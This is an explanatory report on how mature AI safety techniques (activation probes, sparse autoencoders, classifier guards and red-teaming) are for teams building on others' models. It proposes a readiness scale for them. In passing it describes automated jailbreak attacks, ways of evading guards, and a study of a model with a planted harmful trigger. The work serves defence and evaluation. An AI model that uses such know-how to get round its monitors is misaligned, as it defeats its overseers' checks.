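# Readiness levels for AI alignment techniques outside frontier laboratories

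## The four techniques and what a team needs to use them

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using billions of numerical weights that its developer set by training it on a vast amount of text. Few organisations train such models. Most companies that offer a chatbot, coding assistant or automated agent build it on a model from a laboratory such as OpenAI, Google or Meta, and they take on the model's faults along with its abilities. The model may repeat personal data, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or help a user plan a crime. A safety technique is a method meant to make an AI system behave acceptably, or to detect when it does not. A technique's readiness determines how far an adopting team (an engineering team that builds on a model it did not train) can rely on it. Engineers in spaceflight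 and other fields grade readiness on numbered scales.

Developers do much of the work of making a model behave well before an adopting team receives it. They fine-tune the model on examples of good conduct, or use learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, calls safety fine-tuning a core component of modern language models. Safety fine-tuning requires large datasets, heavy computing and access to the training pipeline, so most teams get it already built into the model. Teams can damage it by accident, since later fine-tuning on an unrelated task may bring back suppressed behaviour.

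A team can apply probes, sparse autoencoders, classifier guards and red-teaming to a trained model without changing its weights. Research groups and large AI laboratories did most of the work of developing these techniques, usually with more access to the model than an ordinary customer has.

### Probes

A model turns each token of text into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer. At a given layer, the activations for one token form a vector x. In Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, x has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier trained on such vectors.

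To build one, a team collects texts that it has labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves x for every token at one layer, often a layer near the middle. It then fits a list of weights w, as long as x, and a single number b. For each token the probe computes w·x + b: it multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry of w, adds up the products and adds b. The score of a text with n tokens is the average:

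s = (1/n) × [(w·x₁ + b) + (w·x₂ + b) + … + (w·xₙ + b)]

A standard function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the average token score, s, to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe raises a flag if that value exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, if a text has three tokens with scores of −2, 0.5 and 3, the average is 0.5 and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 produces a flag. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until harmful training texts score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. This is the simplest of the designs that Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In a very long text, one alarming passage barely changes the average, so researchers have designed other probes for long inputs.

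Probes need little extra computation because the model has to produce x anyway. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B has 4,097 fitted numbers. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more elaborate probe, built at the company Reflection AI, that still has only about 350,000 fitted numbers, on a model with 501 billion weights. A probe can also stop an answer before any harmful text comes out, because its score is available while the model is still processing the request.

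A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that the probe may have picked up something correlated with the property, such as how common certain words are. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much accuracy it loses. Whether the model uses the information matters less for a detector, which only has to flag the right cases. The survey's example is an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted trigger that switched on harmful behaviour. They took the difference between the average activations on two small sets of prompts, which could be as simple as a "yes" and a "no" to the question whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. The direction defined by this difference separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. The experimenters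 report that the two groups lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so this was probably an easy case.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually think that a single entry of the activation vector x responds to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

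It has two halves. The encoder turns x into the feature vector f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + d

Here E and D are tables of weights, c and d are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training runs over activations from a large body of text, needs no labels, and makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

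The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) gives this form and a popular alternative, the Top-K SAE, which replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest feature activations for each input.

Training penalizes the size of the features rather than the number that are active, because a tiny change in the weights almost never alters that number, so counting active features gives no useful gradient. The network could reduce the size penalty without becoming sparser by making every feature small and enlarging D to compensate, so developers usually hold the columns of D to a fixed length. Barez and colleagues report that between 10% and 50% of the features in a badly tuned SAE may rarely or never become active, which wastes capacity.

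Training produces features that are numbered but not named. To label them, researchers commonly give a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and have it propose a description. A second model then uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and a close match is evidence that the description is accurate. A team can set an alarm to go off when a feature whose description looks relevant becomes active. It can also train a classifier on f instead of x, which makes the decoder unnecessary. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the company Goodfire trained such a classifier for the Japanese firm Rakuten, using 32,768 features from one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

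An SAE fits one location in one model, so a team must find a published SAE for its exact model or train its own. Public sets exist for several open models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, also lists SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A team using a less popular model may not find a published SAE for it.

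### Classifier guards and prompted judges

A classifier guard is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not. It can check the user's message before the main model receives it, and if it labels the message unsafe, the system refuses without passing it on. It can also check the main model's reply before the user sees it, which can catch what the input check missed. For example, someone might disguise a question about bomb-making well enough to pass the input check, but the instructions in the reply may still give it away. To check outputs, the system must either hold back the whole reply until the check is done or check it piece by piece as it streams out.

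Most current guards are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, describes several that handle both prompts and responses and return a label and a risk category. One family has versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, much smaller than most of the models they protect. Some newer guards are harder to distinguish from probes. *PGuard* (2026) separates "external" guards, which run their own model on the text, from "native" guards, which use signals from inside the protected model. Here "classifier guard" means the external kind.

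A prompted judge does the same job with a general language model not trained for it. The team writes an instruction, attaches the text and parses the answer. Someone can change a judge's rules in an afternoon by rewriting the prompt, whereas a guard's rules are in its weights, so changing them takes new labelled data and more training. However, judges can be sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to adversarial framing of the text, according to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026). Specialised guards have weaknesses too, such as obfuscated language and replies that open with a refusal and then help anyway.

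OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard falls between the two. OpenAI trained it for general safety classification, and the adopting team supplies a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for developers who lack enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk and can accept slower answers. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI found classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks.

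These options also differ in cost. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a judge as capable as the main model on every request could double the bill. They propose a cascade, in which a cheap probe passes only its uncertain cases to an expensive judge. The cascade needs two thresholds. The system lets through requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those it scores above the upper one, and sends the rest to the judge.

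### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Probes, SAEs and guards run on live traffic, whereas red-teaming is a form of testing and does not block anything by itself.

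In a manual campaign, people try to break the system by hand, usually with instructions about which harms to look for. This takes skilled staff, planning and time, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) judges it too slow and costly to repeat often. In an automated campaign, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge model decides whether the attack worked. The attacker then revises its prompt and tries again. Automated attackers can run thousands of attempts, but *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) cites researchers who find them limited in creativity and coverage. In a hybrid campaign, the machine generates candidate attacks and people refine and confirm them. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* also notes that small companies and single developers increasingly have to red-team their own systems without a large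 organisation's infrastructure.

The method now involves much more than writing clever prompts. Given a harmful objective, the automated attacker built by Alfano and colleagues can send messages to the target agent, alter the results that the agent's tools return, or rewind the conversation and try another continuation. Against Reflection AI's own model, Beam, it achieved half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each and 84 within 256. PAIR, an older automated method, achieved 54 within 256. A success rate therefore means little without the number of queries allowed, and a campaign that finds nothing shows only that those attackers failed with that much effort.

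A campaign produces a success rate and transcripts of both successful and failed attacks. The transcripts are often more useful to the team than the rate because they show what to fix, can serve as test cases for a guard and, once labelled, can be used to train a probe. Labelling takes care because the target may have refused, so a harmful objective does not always lead to a harmful reply. The Reflection AI researchers had a language model split each conversation into chunks and label each chunk, and they left doubtful chunks unlabelled.

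### Measuring a detector's errors

A probe, an SAE-based classifier or a guard usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at or above which the system raises a flag. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the detector does not flag, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it does flag, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even at this low rate, 99 of the 189 flags are false alarms, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. In a real service, harmful requests may be far rarer than one in a hundred, which would make the proportion of false alarms higher.

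Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also disrupts more innocent users, so the choice depends on which error is worse. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The false alarm rate also depends on the unit being counted. A detector that scores every token of a long session has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, and one alarm can interrupt the whole session, so the Reflection AI team set its thresholds by the share of harmless conversations flagged.

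A probe's false-positive rate at a given threshold can change on new data. Alfano and colleagues chose a threshold so that their probe would flag at most 1% of the harmless conversations in their held-out validation data. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source and 2% of 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity. A team that copies a published threshold should expect similar differences, and needs harmless examples from its own users to measure them.

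AUROC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

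AUROC can mislead because it includes performance at thresholds no one would use. On a test that paired the 750 harmless cybersecurity questions with 1,000 harmful requests, the Reflection AI probe had an AUROC of 0.962, slightly higher than three prompted judges, which had 0.948 to 0.957. When the researchers counted only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 10%, all three judges did slightly better than the probe. A team that can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1% should look for the miss rate at that setting and use AUROC as a rough first filter.

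### Three kinds of access

Researchers who evaluate models usually distinguish black-box access (sending queries and seeing outputs), grey-box access (seeing some of the internals) and white-box access (seeing everything and being able to retrain the model), as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does. For a team adopting a technique, it is more useful to ask who holds the weights and who runs the servers.

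| Technique | Hosted API only | Open weights, run by someone else | Open weights, own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guard or prompted judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red-teaming | Through the text interface | Through the text interface, or on a private copy | Yes, including attacks that use the model's internals |
| Probe | Only on a second model | On a second model or a private copy | Yes, on live traffic |
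| SAE | Only on a second model | On a second model or a private copy | Yes, if an SAE for the model exists or the team trains one |

A team with only a hosted API sends text to a closed model and gets text back. Guards, judges and red-teaming work because they need only text. Probes and SAEs can't be used on the main model because they need its activations, and one obstacle to offering those over an API is their size. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that four layers of activations from Qwen3-8B for an 8,000-token input come to 268 megabytes, too much to return in an ordinary response. The text itself would take a few dozen kilobytes.

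The workaround is to probe a different model. The team runs a small open model on its own machine, feeds it the same text that goes to the main model, and trains a probe or an SAE on the small model's activations, as Rakuten did. This can detect content in the text, such as a phone number or a request for malware, but it doesn't show how the main model processes that text. It may also miss a disguised request that the main model can decode and the small one cannot.

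A team whose open-weight model runs on someone else's servers typically gets back only text, but it can download the same weights, train probes on a private copy and replay conversations through it. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that replaying works. The researchers trained monitors to detect whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Monitors that used activations from an exact replay performed almost identically to monitors that used the live ones. The researchers also reworded the conversation, changed its format or added a system prompt before replaying it. The best of these altered versions trailed the original by at most 0.014 AUROC, though rewording alone lowered performance much more in some cases, from 0.97 to 0.87 for one model. In every test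 the same model processed the text again, so the results support using a private copy but provide little evidence about using a small stand-in from another family.

A few services have offered remote access to model internals. Goodfire launched Ember, with SAE features for Llama models. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* describes an interface to SAE features for Llama 3.3 70B. It accepts up to four prompts of 256 tokens per request, which is enough for an experiment but far too low for a product.

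A team that runs models on its own servers can use all four techniques, and the remaining obstacle is engineering. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, has been able to save activations since version 0.18. The first release of this feature wrote them to disk and covered only the prompt's tokens, which suits collecting training data better than stopping a bad answer halfway. Live probing is harder because a busy server processes tokens from many users in one batch and rearranges the batch at every step, so the software must track which activations belong to which user. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that does this for vLLM. The library is new, includes no trained probes, and supports only a narrow range of vLLM versions because it depends on undocumented parts of the program. When a probe triggers a stop, the model will probably produce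 at least one more token before stopping.

Running a probe can add only a modest load. Alfano and colleagues tested theirs with four graphics processors serving Beam to 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Reserving a fifth processor for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

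## Technology readiness scales and their adaptation to machine learning

In 1974 Stan Sadin of NASA headquarters devised a scale for judging how mature a technology was before a space project relied on it. NASA formally defined seven levels in 1989 and moved to nine in the 1990s. The nine-level version then spread beyond spaceflight. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits US government spending for Congress, concluded that the Department of Defense was taking greater risks than private companies would by adopting technologies at an earlier stage. It recommended wider use of readiness levels, and in 2001 the department endorsed them for major new programmes. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for the scale, ISO 16290, in 2013. A year later the European Union built the levels into Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. Its successor,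 Horizon Europe, often uses them to decide which projects qualify for which grants.

| Level | What the developers have done | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles | Basic research |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application | On paper |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works | Laboratory |
| 4 | Validated a component or rough assembly | Laboratory |
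| 5 | Validated a component or rough assembly | Relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system or a subsystem | Relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system | Operational environment (for NASA, space) |
| 8 | Completed the final system and qualified it for use | Final tests, on the ground or in space |
| 9 | Used the final system successfully | Real missions |

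Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the test takes place. An assembly that worked on a laboratory bench must also work in conditions that resemble its intended use, and a better result on the same bench doesn't raise its level. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) defends this emphasis on test setting for AI. A written description usually shows where a test took place, the criterion applies in almost any field, and it reflects the remaining risk that a good result won't lead to a dependable product.

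A readiness level therefore measures the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the technology. Suppose one detector catches 99% of attacks in a public benchmark, and another catches 85% in a pilot with real users. The second has the higher level because the team running it knows more about how it will behave, though it may well be the worse detector.

### Reviews, planned returns and the weakest part

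Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues produced the most detailed adaptation for machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021). They came from companies, universities and NASA laboratories. They considered the full spacecraft process excessive for most software, but they also thought that machine learning teams rushed models into products after testing them on a few tidy datasets.

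"Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems" describes a scale of ten levels, from 0 to 9. At level 0 researchers work out an idea, and at levels 1 and 2 they test it on sample data, simulations or public benchmarks. At level 3 engineers improve the code so that other people can build on it. Level 4 requires real data from the intended use, and measures of success that begin to reflect what users care about. At level 5 the model becomes part of a larger application and passes from researchers to a product team, a handover at which many projects stall. Levels 6 and 7 cover product-quality code and integration with existing systems. At level 8 the team tests the final system under expected conditions, for instance in shadow mode, where it processes live data but its outputs don't affect users. Level 9 is deployment, with constant monitoring for changes in the data.

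Each level ends in a gated review, a meeting at which a panel passes the technology or lists the work still to do. The head of the research team is the only reviewer at level 0, engineers join the panel at level 3, and by level 8 everyone with a stake in the product has a representative. The team keeps a running record of its data, assumptions and known weak spots. It also gives each requirement a risk score, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the component's value on a scale from 1 to 10. A component with a value of 9 and a 20% chance of failing scores 1.8, so it deserves attention before one with a value of 2 and a 50% chance, which scores 1.

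Technologies can also move down the scale, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. Some switchbacks happen because integration exposes an unnoticed gap, and others because a review panel sends a component back. A few are automatic. If a team changes any component of a deployed system, the system returns to level 7 or lower. After a switchback, the component has to meet the requirements of each level and pass its reviews again, so retraining the model on extra data is not enough.

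A system has the same readiness level as its least ready part. For example, a cascade in which a new probe at level 4 is followed by a well-established judge at level 8 is a level 4 system.

Teams that adopt existing models rarely start at the lowest level. In this framework, a company using an off-the-shelf image recogniser can enter at level 3, but it must then work through the later levels one at a time using its own data. According to Lavin and colleagues, companies usually fine-tune a pretrained model and deploy it, which skips levels 5 to 7.

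Several case studies support the framework. In a product for inspecting manufactured parts, the data varied so much between sites that the balance between false positives and missed defects shifted, and the developers added a check for this to their automated release tests. A meteor camera network wrongly recorded fireflies and other insects as meteors at its stations in Australia and New Zealand. Both cases show why testing at one site is not enough. They are weaker evidence for the framework, because its creators selected and reported the cases and did not compare them with similar projects that did not use it.

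### Scope, data and people

A single readiness rating may not show how much a technology is supposed to do. According to Vasquez and colleagues, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo addressed this by plotting readiness against generality in a 2020 report for AI Watch, the European Commission's programme for monitoring AI. A technology built for a narrow, controlled task may reach the highest levels while a more general version is still basic research, so a readiness level means little unless the task is stated. For example, a filter for credit card numbers and a filter for "anything harmful" might use the same method, but they should not share a rating.

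In 2019, Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer replaced criteria about manufacturing with six dimensions suited to AI, in work that Vasquez and colleagues also summarise. The first two are whether the developers have specified the use and how mature the algorithm is. The other four concern data: whether it exists, its format and quality, whether its use is legal, and whether the developers have captured the expert knowledge the task needs. The lowest of the six sets the overall level, so a model with excellent results gets a low rating if nobody has established the right to use its training data.

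In national security, Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, put five gates in front of the ordinary levels. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, explain them for military systems:

- **Alignment:** the system's behaviour fits the goals, ethical limits and rules that its human commanders have set.
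- **Justified confidence:** tests across many conditions, including stress tests, give good reason to rely on it.
- **Governance:** somebody is accountable for the system, controls its versions, monitors it and can shut it off.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data cover the conditions of use. A drone's vision model trained only on summer images would score low for winter operations.
- **Human readiness:** operators have learned when to trust the system and when to overrule it.

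A system has to meet a minimum standard on all five criteria. According to Vasquez and colleagues, the case studies in this line of work include commercially mature systems, at level 9 on the traditional scale, that score as low as 1 once the gates apply. The systems that Browne and colleagues rated were hypothetical, however, so the scores show how strict the rules are but not how many real products would fail them. Browne and Bailey also allow exceptions, such as letting commanders with an urgent need deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion, provided the assessment records the shortfall.

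Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, treat trust as a separate axis with nine levels. At the lowest levels, only the system's designer has to find its performance acceptable and understandable. The judgement then passes to a tester, later to an operator in increasingly realistic settings, and at level 9 to the whole community of operators. Plotting trust against technical readiness shows where operators may trust an immature system too much or ignore a mature one that would help them. Frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore a useful system, and the paper cites research in which pilots switched off critical alarm systems for this reason. The same could happen to a safety detector with a high false-positive rate.

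Policy researchers have also taken up readiness levels. The New Lines Institute (2026) recommended that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation convene a working group on "Autonomy Readiness Levels".

### One scale with caps

Vasquez and colleagues combined three of these schemes: the European Commission version, the machine learning levels of Lavin and colleagues, and the six dimensions of Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues. They wanted raters to be able to assign a level from a written description, without access to a company's internal reviews.

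| Unified level | Evidence required | Level in Lavin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles, but no experiment | 0 |
| 2 | Exploratory experiments on sample or synthetic data | 1 |
| 3 | Proof of principle on benchmarks or in simulation, with defined metrics | 2 |
| 4 | Components working together in a controlled environment | 3 |
| 5 | Validation on real, representative data in a relevant environment | 4 |
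| 6 | Demonstration as part of a larger workflow | 5 |
| 7 | Pilot in the operational environment | 6–7 |
| 8 | Complete system that has passed verification and any required certification | 8 |
| 9 | Sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance | 9 |

The rater first finds the most advanced environment for which the description contains evidence. This gives a provisional level, ℓ. The rater then looks for known gaps in each of the six dimensions and assigns each a cap, c. A serious gap gets a cap of 4 and a milder one a cap of 6, while a dimension with no known gap gets 9, which has no effect. A further cap, ρ, is 7 for systems in a regulated field without a stated certification, and 9 otherwise. The final level is the smallest of these numbers:

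level = min(ℓ, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, ρ)

One test case was a thesis on detecting tomatoes in images. It provisionally scored level 5 because its experiments used real data. But according to the thesis, some classes were much more common than others in the validation data, and this gap in data quality limited it to a final level of 4.

Several rules keep raters from scoring too generously. Raters don't count planned work, and when they are unsure between two neighbouring levels, they assign the lower one. If the tests covered a narrower task than the description claims, the rater assigns the level that the evidence supports for the broader claim. A product also doesn't inherit the maturity of its components, so including a pretrained model that has reached level 9 elsewhere doesn't put the product at level 9. This last rule matters a great deal to adopting teams because they build almost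 everything from other people's components.

A cap applies only if the description contains positive evidence of a gap, so an omission does not lower the rating. This is reasonable for an automatic rater that sees only a short text, since it would otherwise mark down every author who left something out. It is too lenient for a team choosing a safety product, because a vendor who never mentions data quality would be rated higher than one who reports a flaw.

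Vasquez and colleagues also automated the rating. One language model agent assesses the environment, six others each check one dimension for gaps, and program code takes the minimum. A final agent reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it. On ten graduate theses, the panel's ratings averaged 4.5. A single model applying the European Commission version averaged 6.2 and put six of the ten at level 7, a prototype in operational use. It gave one thesis a 7 because the algorithm had reconstructed a physical object with a real camera, despite reporting in the same answer that the test involved only one object.

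The theses had no expert ratings for comparison, so the experiment can't show which scores were right. Student projects seldom reach operational use, though, which makes the lower scores more believable. The panel also made mistakes. Its environment agent gave an image model a provisional 7 because anyone could reach it on a public server. Vasquez and colleagues consider this reading doubtful, since a public server is not a pilot with real users. A cap lowered that thesis's score to 4.

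### Objections and replies

Readiness scales were developed for hardware whose failures engineers can usually predict and reproduce. Browne and Bailey argue that AI systems fail differently. A model might perform well as a prototype in an operational environment (level 7) and still fail when its inputs differ from its training data. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers can track the weight and power use of a spacecraft part as it matures, but the quality of a system's decisions is much harder to measure, especially if the system has to work in circumstances that nobody has fully listed.

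The adapted scales require more varied tests and continued testing after launch. This helps, but a level still describes only the conditions tested. Browne and Bailey accept that no framework can guarantee performance in unforeseen situations. For an adopting team, this means a level should always come with a description of the data behind it.

Lavin and colleagues object that the traditional scale treats progress as one-way. Software changes constantly, and an update to one component can invalidate evidence about the whole system. Switchbacks address this well in principle, but they depend on the team knowing something has changed. A team that calls a hosted model through an API may not know when the provider updates it.

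Developers who rate their own work have an incentive to overstate its maturity, because funders and customers reward high ratings. Even without that incentive, raters disagree. Vasquez and colleagues describe an earlier system, a language model fine-tuned to estimate readiness levels, that matched expert ratings exactly for four of eight prototypes and came within one level for three more. A difference of one level can separate a laboratory test from a test on realistic data. Review panels with outside members and a requirement to quote evidence for each rating reduce overrating, but neither removes the incentive. Browne and Bailey also concede that governance checks can turn into "box-checking".

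Hobbs and colleagues note the complaint that readiness levels lose meaning outside spaceflight, which may be why so many specialised versions exist. These versions use terms inconsistently, so a level number is useful only if the reader knows which scale it belongs to. "Proof of concept" is level 3 on NASA's scale but level 4 on Lavin and colleagues' scale, where level 4 corresponds to NASA's level 5. Browne and colleagues and Vasquez and colleagues both call their scales "AIRL" but use different criteria.

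For safety techniques, the most serious omission from NASA's scale is deliberate attack, which none of its nine definitions mentions. People who want to get past a classifier guard can study its defences and adapt, unlike the radiation and vacuum a spacecraft has to withstand. Some of the adaptations partly address this. Lavin and colleagues call for tests with adversarial examples at level 6 and warn that attackers may contaminate training data, and Browne and Bailey include red-teaming in their tests of alignment and confidence. The unified scale has no cap for weakness under attack, so a guard could in theory reach level 9 after long monitored service in which no capable attacker had tried to break it.

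Attackers can reasonably be treated as part of the operational environment, so that any test at level 7 or above has to include them, but this reading leaves much to the rater's judgment. Attack methods also improve, so evidence from last year's attacks loses value even if the guard and the model behind it stay the same.

### Attempts to rate alignment techniques

Few published works apply readiness levels to alignment techniques. The clearest example is a remark in *AGI Safety*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. In a passage on feasibility, the chapter says that most of the proposed solutions it discusses have "very low Technology Readiness Levels", and it explains NASA's scale in a footnote. It doesn't assign a numerical level to any technique or give evidence for the remark.

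Its subject also differs from the problem an adopting team faces. CeSIA asks how to keep future systems of human-level or greater ability under control, and whether today's methods would still work if such a system tried to deceive its developers. The chapter calls learning from human feedback fragile and insufficient on its own, yet developers have used that method in commercial chatbots for years. Both facts fit the trade-off between readiness and generality. Learning from human feedback has a long operational record at making chatbots more helpful and less offensive, but no comparable record at controlling a deceptive system more capable than its overseers. The textbook's remark is plausible for the second task and shouldn't be applied to the first.

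*Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) is broader but uses a coarser scale. This catalogue, written for the Global Partnership on AI, contains about 80 articles on risks and safety measures, and it divides the measures into established solutions and those still under development. Hodes and Corruble present this division as a way for policymakers to judge maturity, but they state that the catalogue mainly lists solutions and does not comprehensively evaluate their effectiveness. CeSIA led the research, so the catalogue and the textbook are not independent.

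Other assessments describe maturity in words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls safety cases for AI "extremely nascent" compared with those in other industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper also places red-teaming at an early stage, because practitioners often disagree about its definition, its goals, who should be on the team, and how severe an output must be to cause concern. These disagreements make it hard to assign red-teaming a level, since two raters might have different activities in mind.

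## A readiness scale for safety techniques

None of the published scales quite fits the decision an adopting team has to make about a probe or a guard. The scale below keeps the nine levels and the minimum rule of Vasquez and colleagues, but replaces their six dimensions with six gaps that matter to a team that did not train the model. No standards body has issued this adaptation, nobody has checked whether two raters using it would agree, and some of its lines could reasonably be placed a level higher or lower.

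### Nine levels of evidence

The last column of the table follows a hypothetical bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers as a customer assistant and wants a probe that flags requests for help with fraud.

| Level | Evidence required | The bank's probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | A written reason to expect the technique to work | An engineer argues that activations should differ between fraud requests and ordinary questions |
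| 2. Exploratory test | A trial on a small or artificial sample | The probe separates 50 invented fraud requests from 50 invented ordinary ones |
| 3. Benchmark with baselines | Error rates on labelled data kept apart from the training data, next to those of a simpler method | The probe and a prompted judge both run on a public fraud benchmark |
| 4. Working prototype | A complete detector, with a threshold and a response, running in the laboratory | The probe runs inside the serving software and stops test answers |
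| 5. Representative data | Error rates on data that match the intended use | Fraud staff label past customer chats, and the bank measures both error rates on them |
| 6. Use inside a larger product | A demonstration within the whole product, before launch | In a test copy of the assistant, flags reach the fraud desk and staff practise handling them |
| 7. Live pilot | Operation on real traffic, on a limited scale or in shadow mode | The probe scores 2% of live chats |
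| 8. Tests against written requirements | A finished system that meets limits set in advance | The probe stays within the bank's limits for misses, false alarms, delay and resistance to attack |
| 9. Sustained use | Long operation with monitoring and recalibration | For a year, staff check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and reset the threshold when the error rates move |

Levels 1 to 4 are based on evidence from the laboratory, levels 5 and 6 on evidence from a relevant environment, and levels 7 to 9 on evidence from operation. The step from 4 to 5 is likely to be expensive because somebody has to label real data. From level 5 on, the team needs the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold it intends to use, not just AUROC.

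Level 6 is separate from level 5 because a detector's error rate can depend on what happens to its output. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested detectors that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, one prompted judge returned "review" on 47, which hands the decision to a person. The judge's miss rate is 1.4% if a reviewer catches those 47 actions and 9.8% if nobody reviews them, and testing the judge alone cannot show which rate applies.

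A pilot shows that the technique runs on live traffic, and level 8 adds limits that the team wrote down before seeing the results. Lavin and colleagues recommend canary tests for this stage, in which a small share of users receives the new version first. They also recommend a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases on which the team measures each successive version. Level 9 requires monitoring, however long the technique has been in service. This follows Vasquez and colleagues, who place a launched system without monitoring at level 8. Safety detectors are hard to monitor because the team may learn the right answer late or never. A missed fraud request might surface as a complaint weeks later, so the team has to store the scores to check them then.

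Red-teaming fits the scale with one adjustment. Because it is a testing method rather than a detector, the evidence must show that a campaign finds the flaws that matter in use. A miss is a flaw that the campaign overlooked and real users found, and a false positive is an attack that the judge marked as successful although the reply was harmless. Level 5 requires attackers who resemble the product's likely abusers, working on a realistic copy of the product. At level 9, a team repeats its campaigns and compares their findings with its record of incidents.

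### Technique, task and access

A readiness level is complete only if it specifies the technique, the task and the access of the team that wants to use it. Suppose a laboratory has monitored its closed model with a probe for two years, recalibrating it along the way. The probe is at level 9 for that laboratory and task, but a customer with only a text interface cannot run it. A similar probe on a small open model would be a different detector with different errors, so the laboratory's two years of use would provide little evidence about its reliability.

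Under NASA's guidance on technology assessment, a proven system that engineers move into a new design and a new environment drops to level 5 at first. It may return to level 6 or 7 if analysis shows that the new conditions are close to the old ones, but "it is no longer at TRL 9". ECSS (2017), the European body that writes space standards, lets a project reuse a level declared elsewhere and adds an assessment of the new conditions of use. The scale here is slightly stricter than NASA's. A technique that moves to a new task drops to level 4, because level 5 requires data from the new task.

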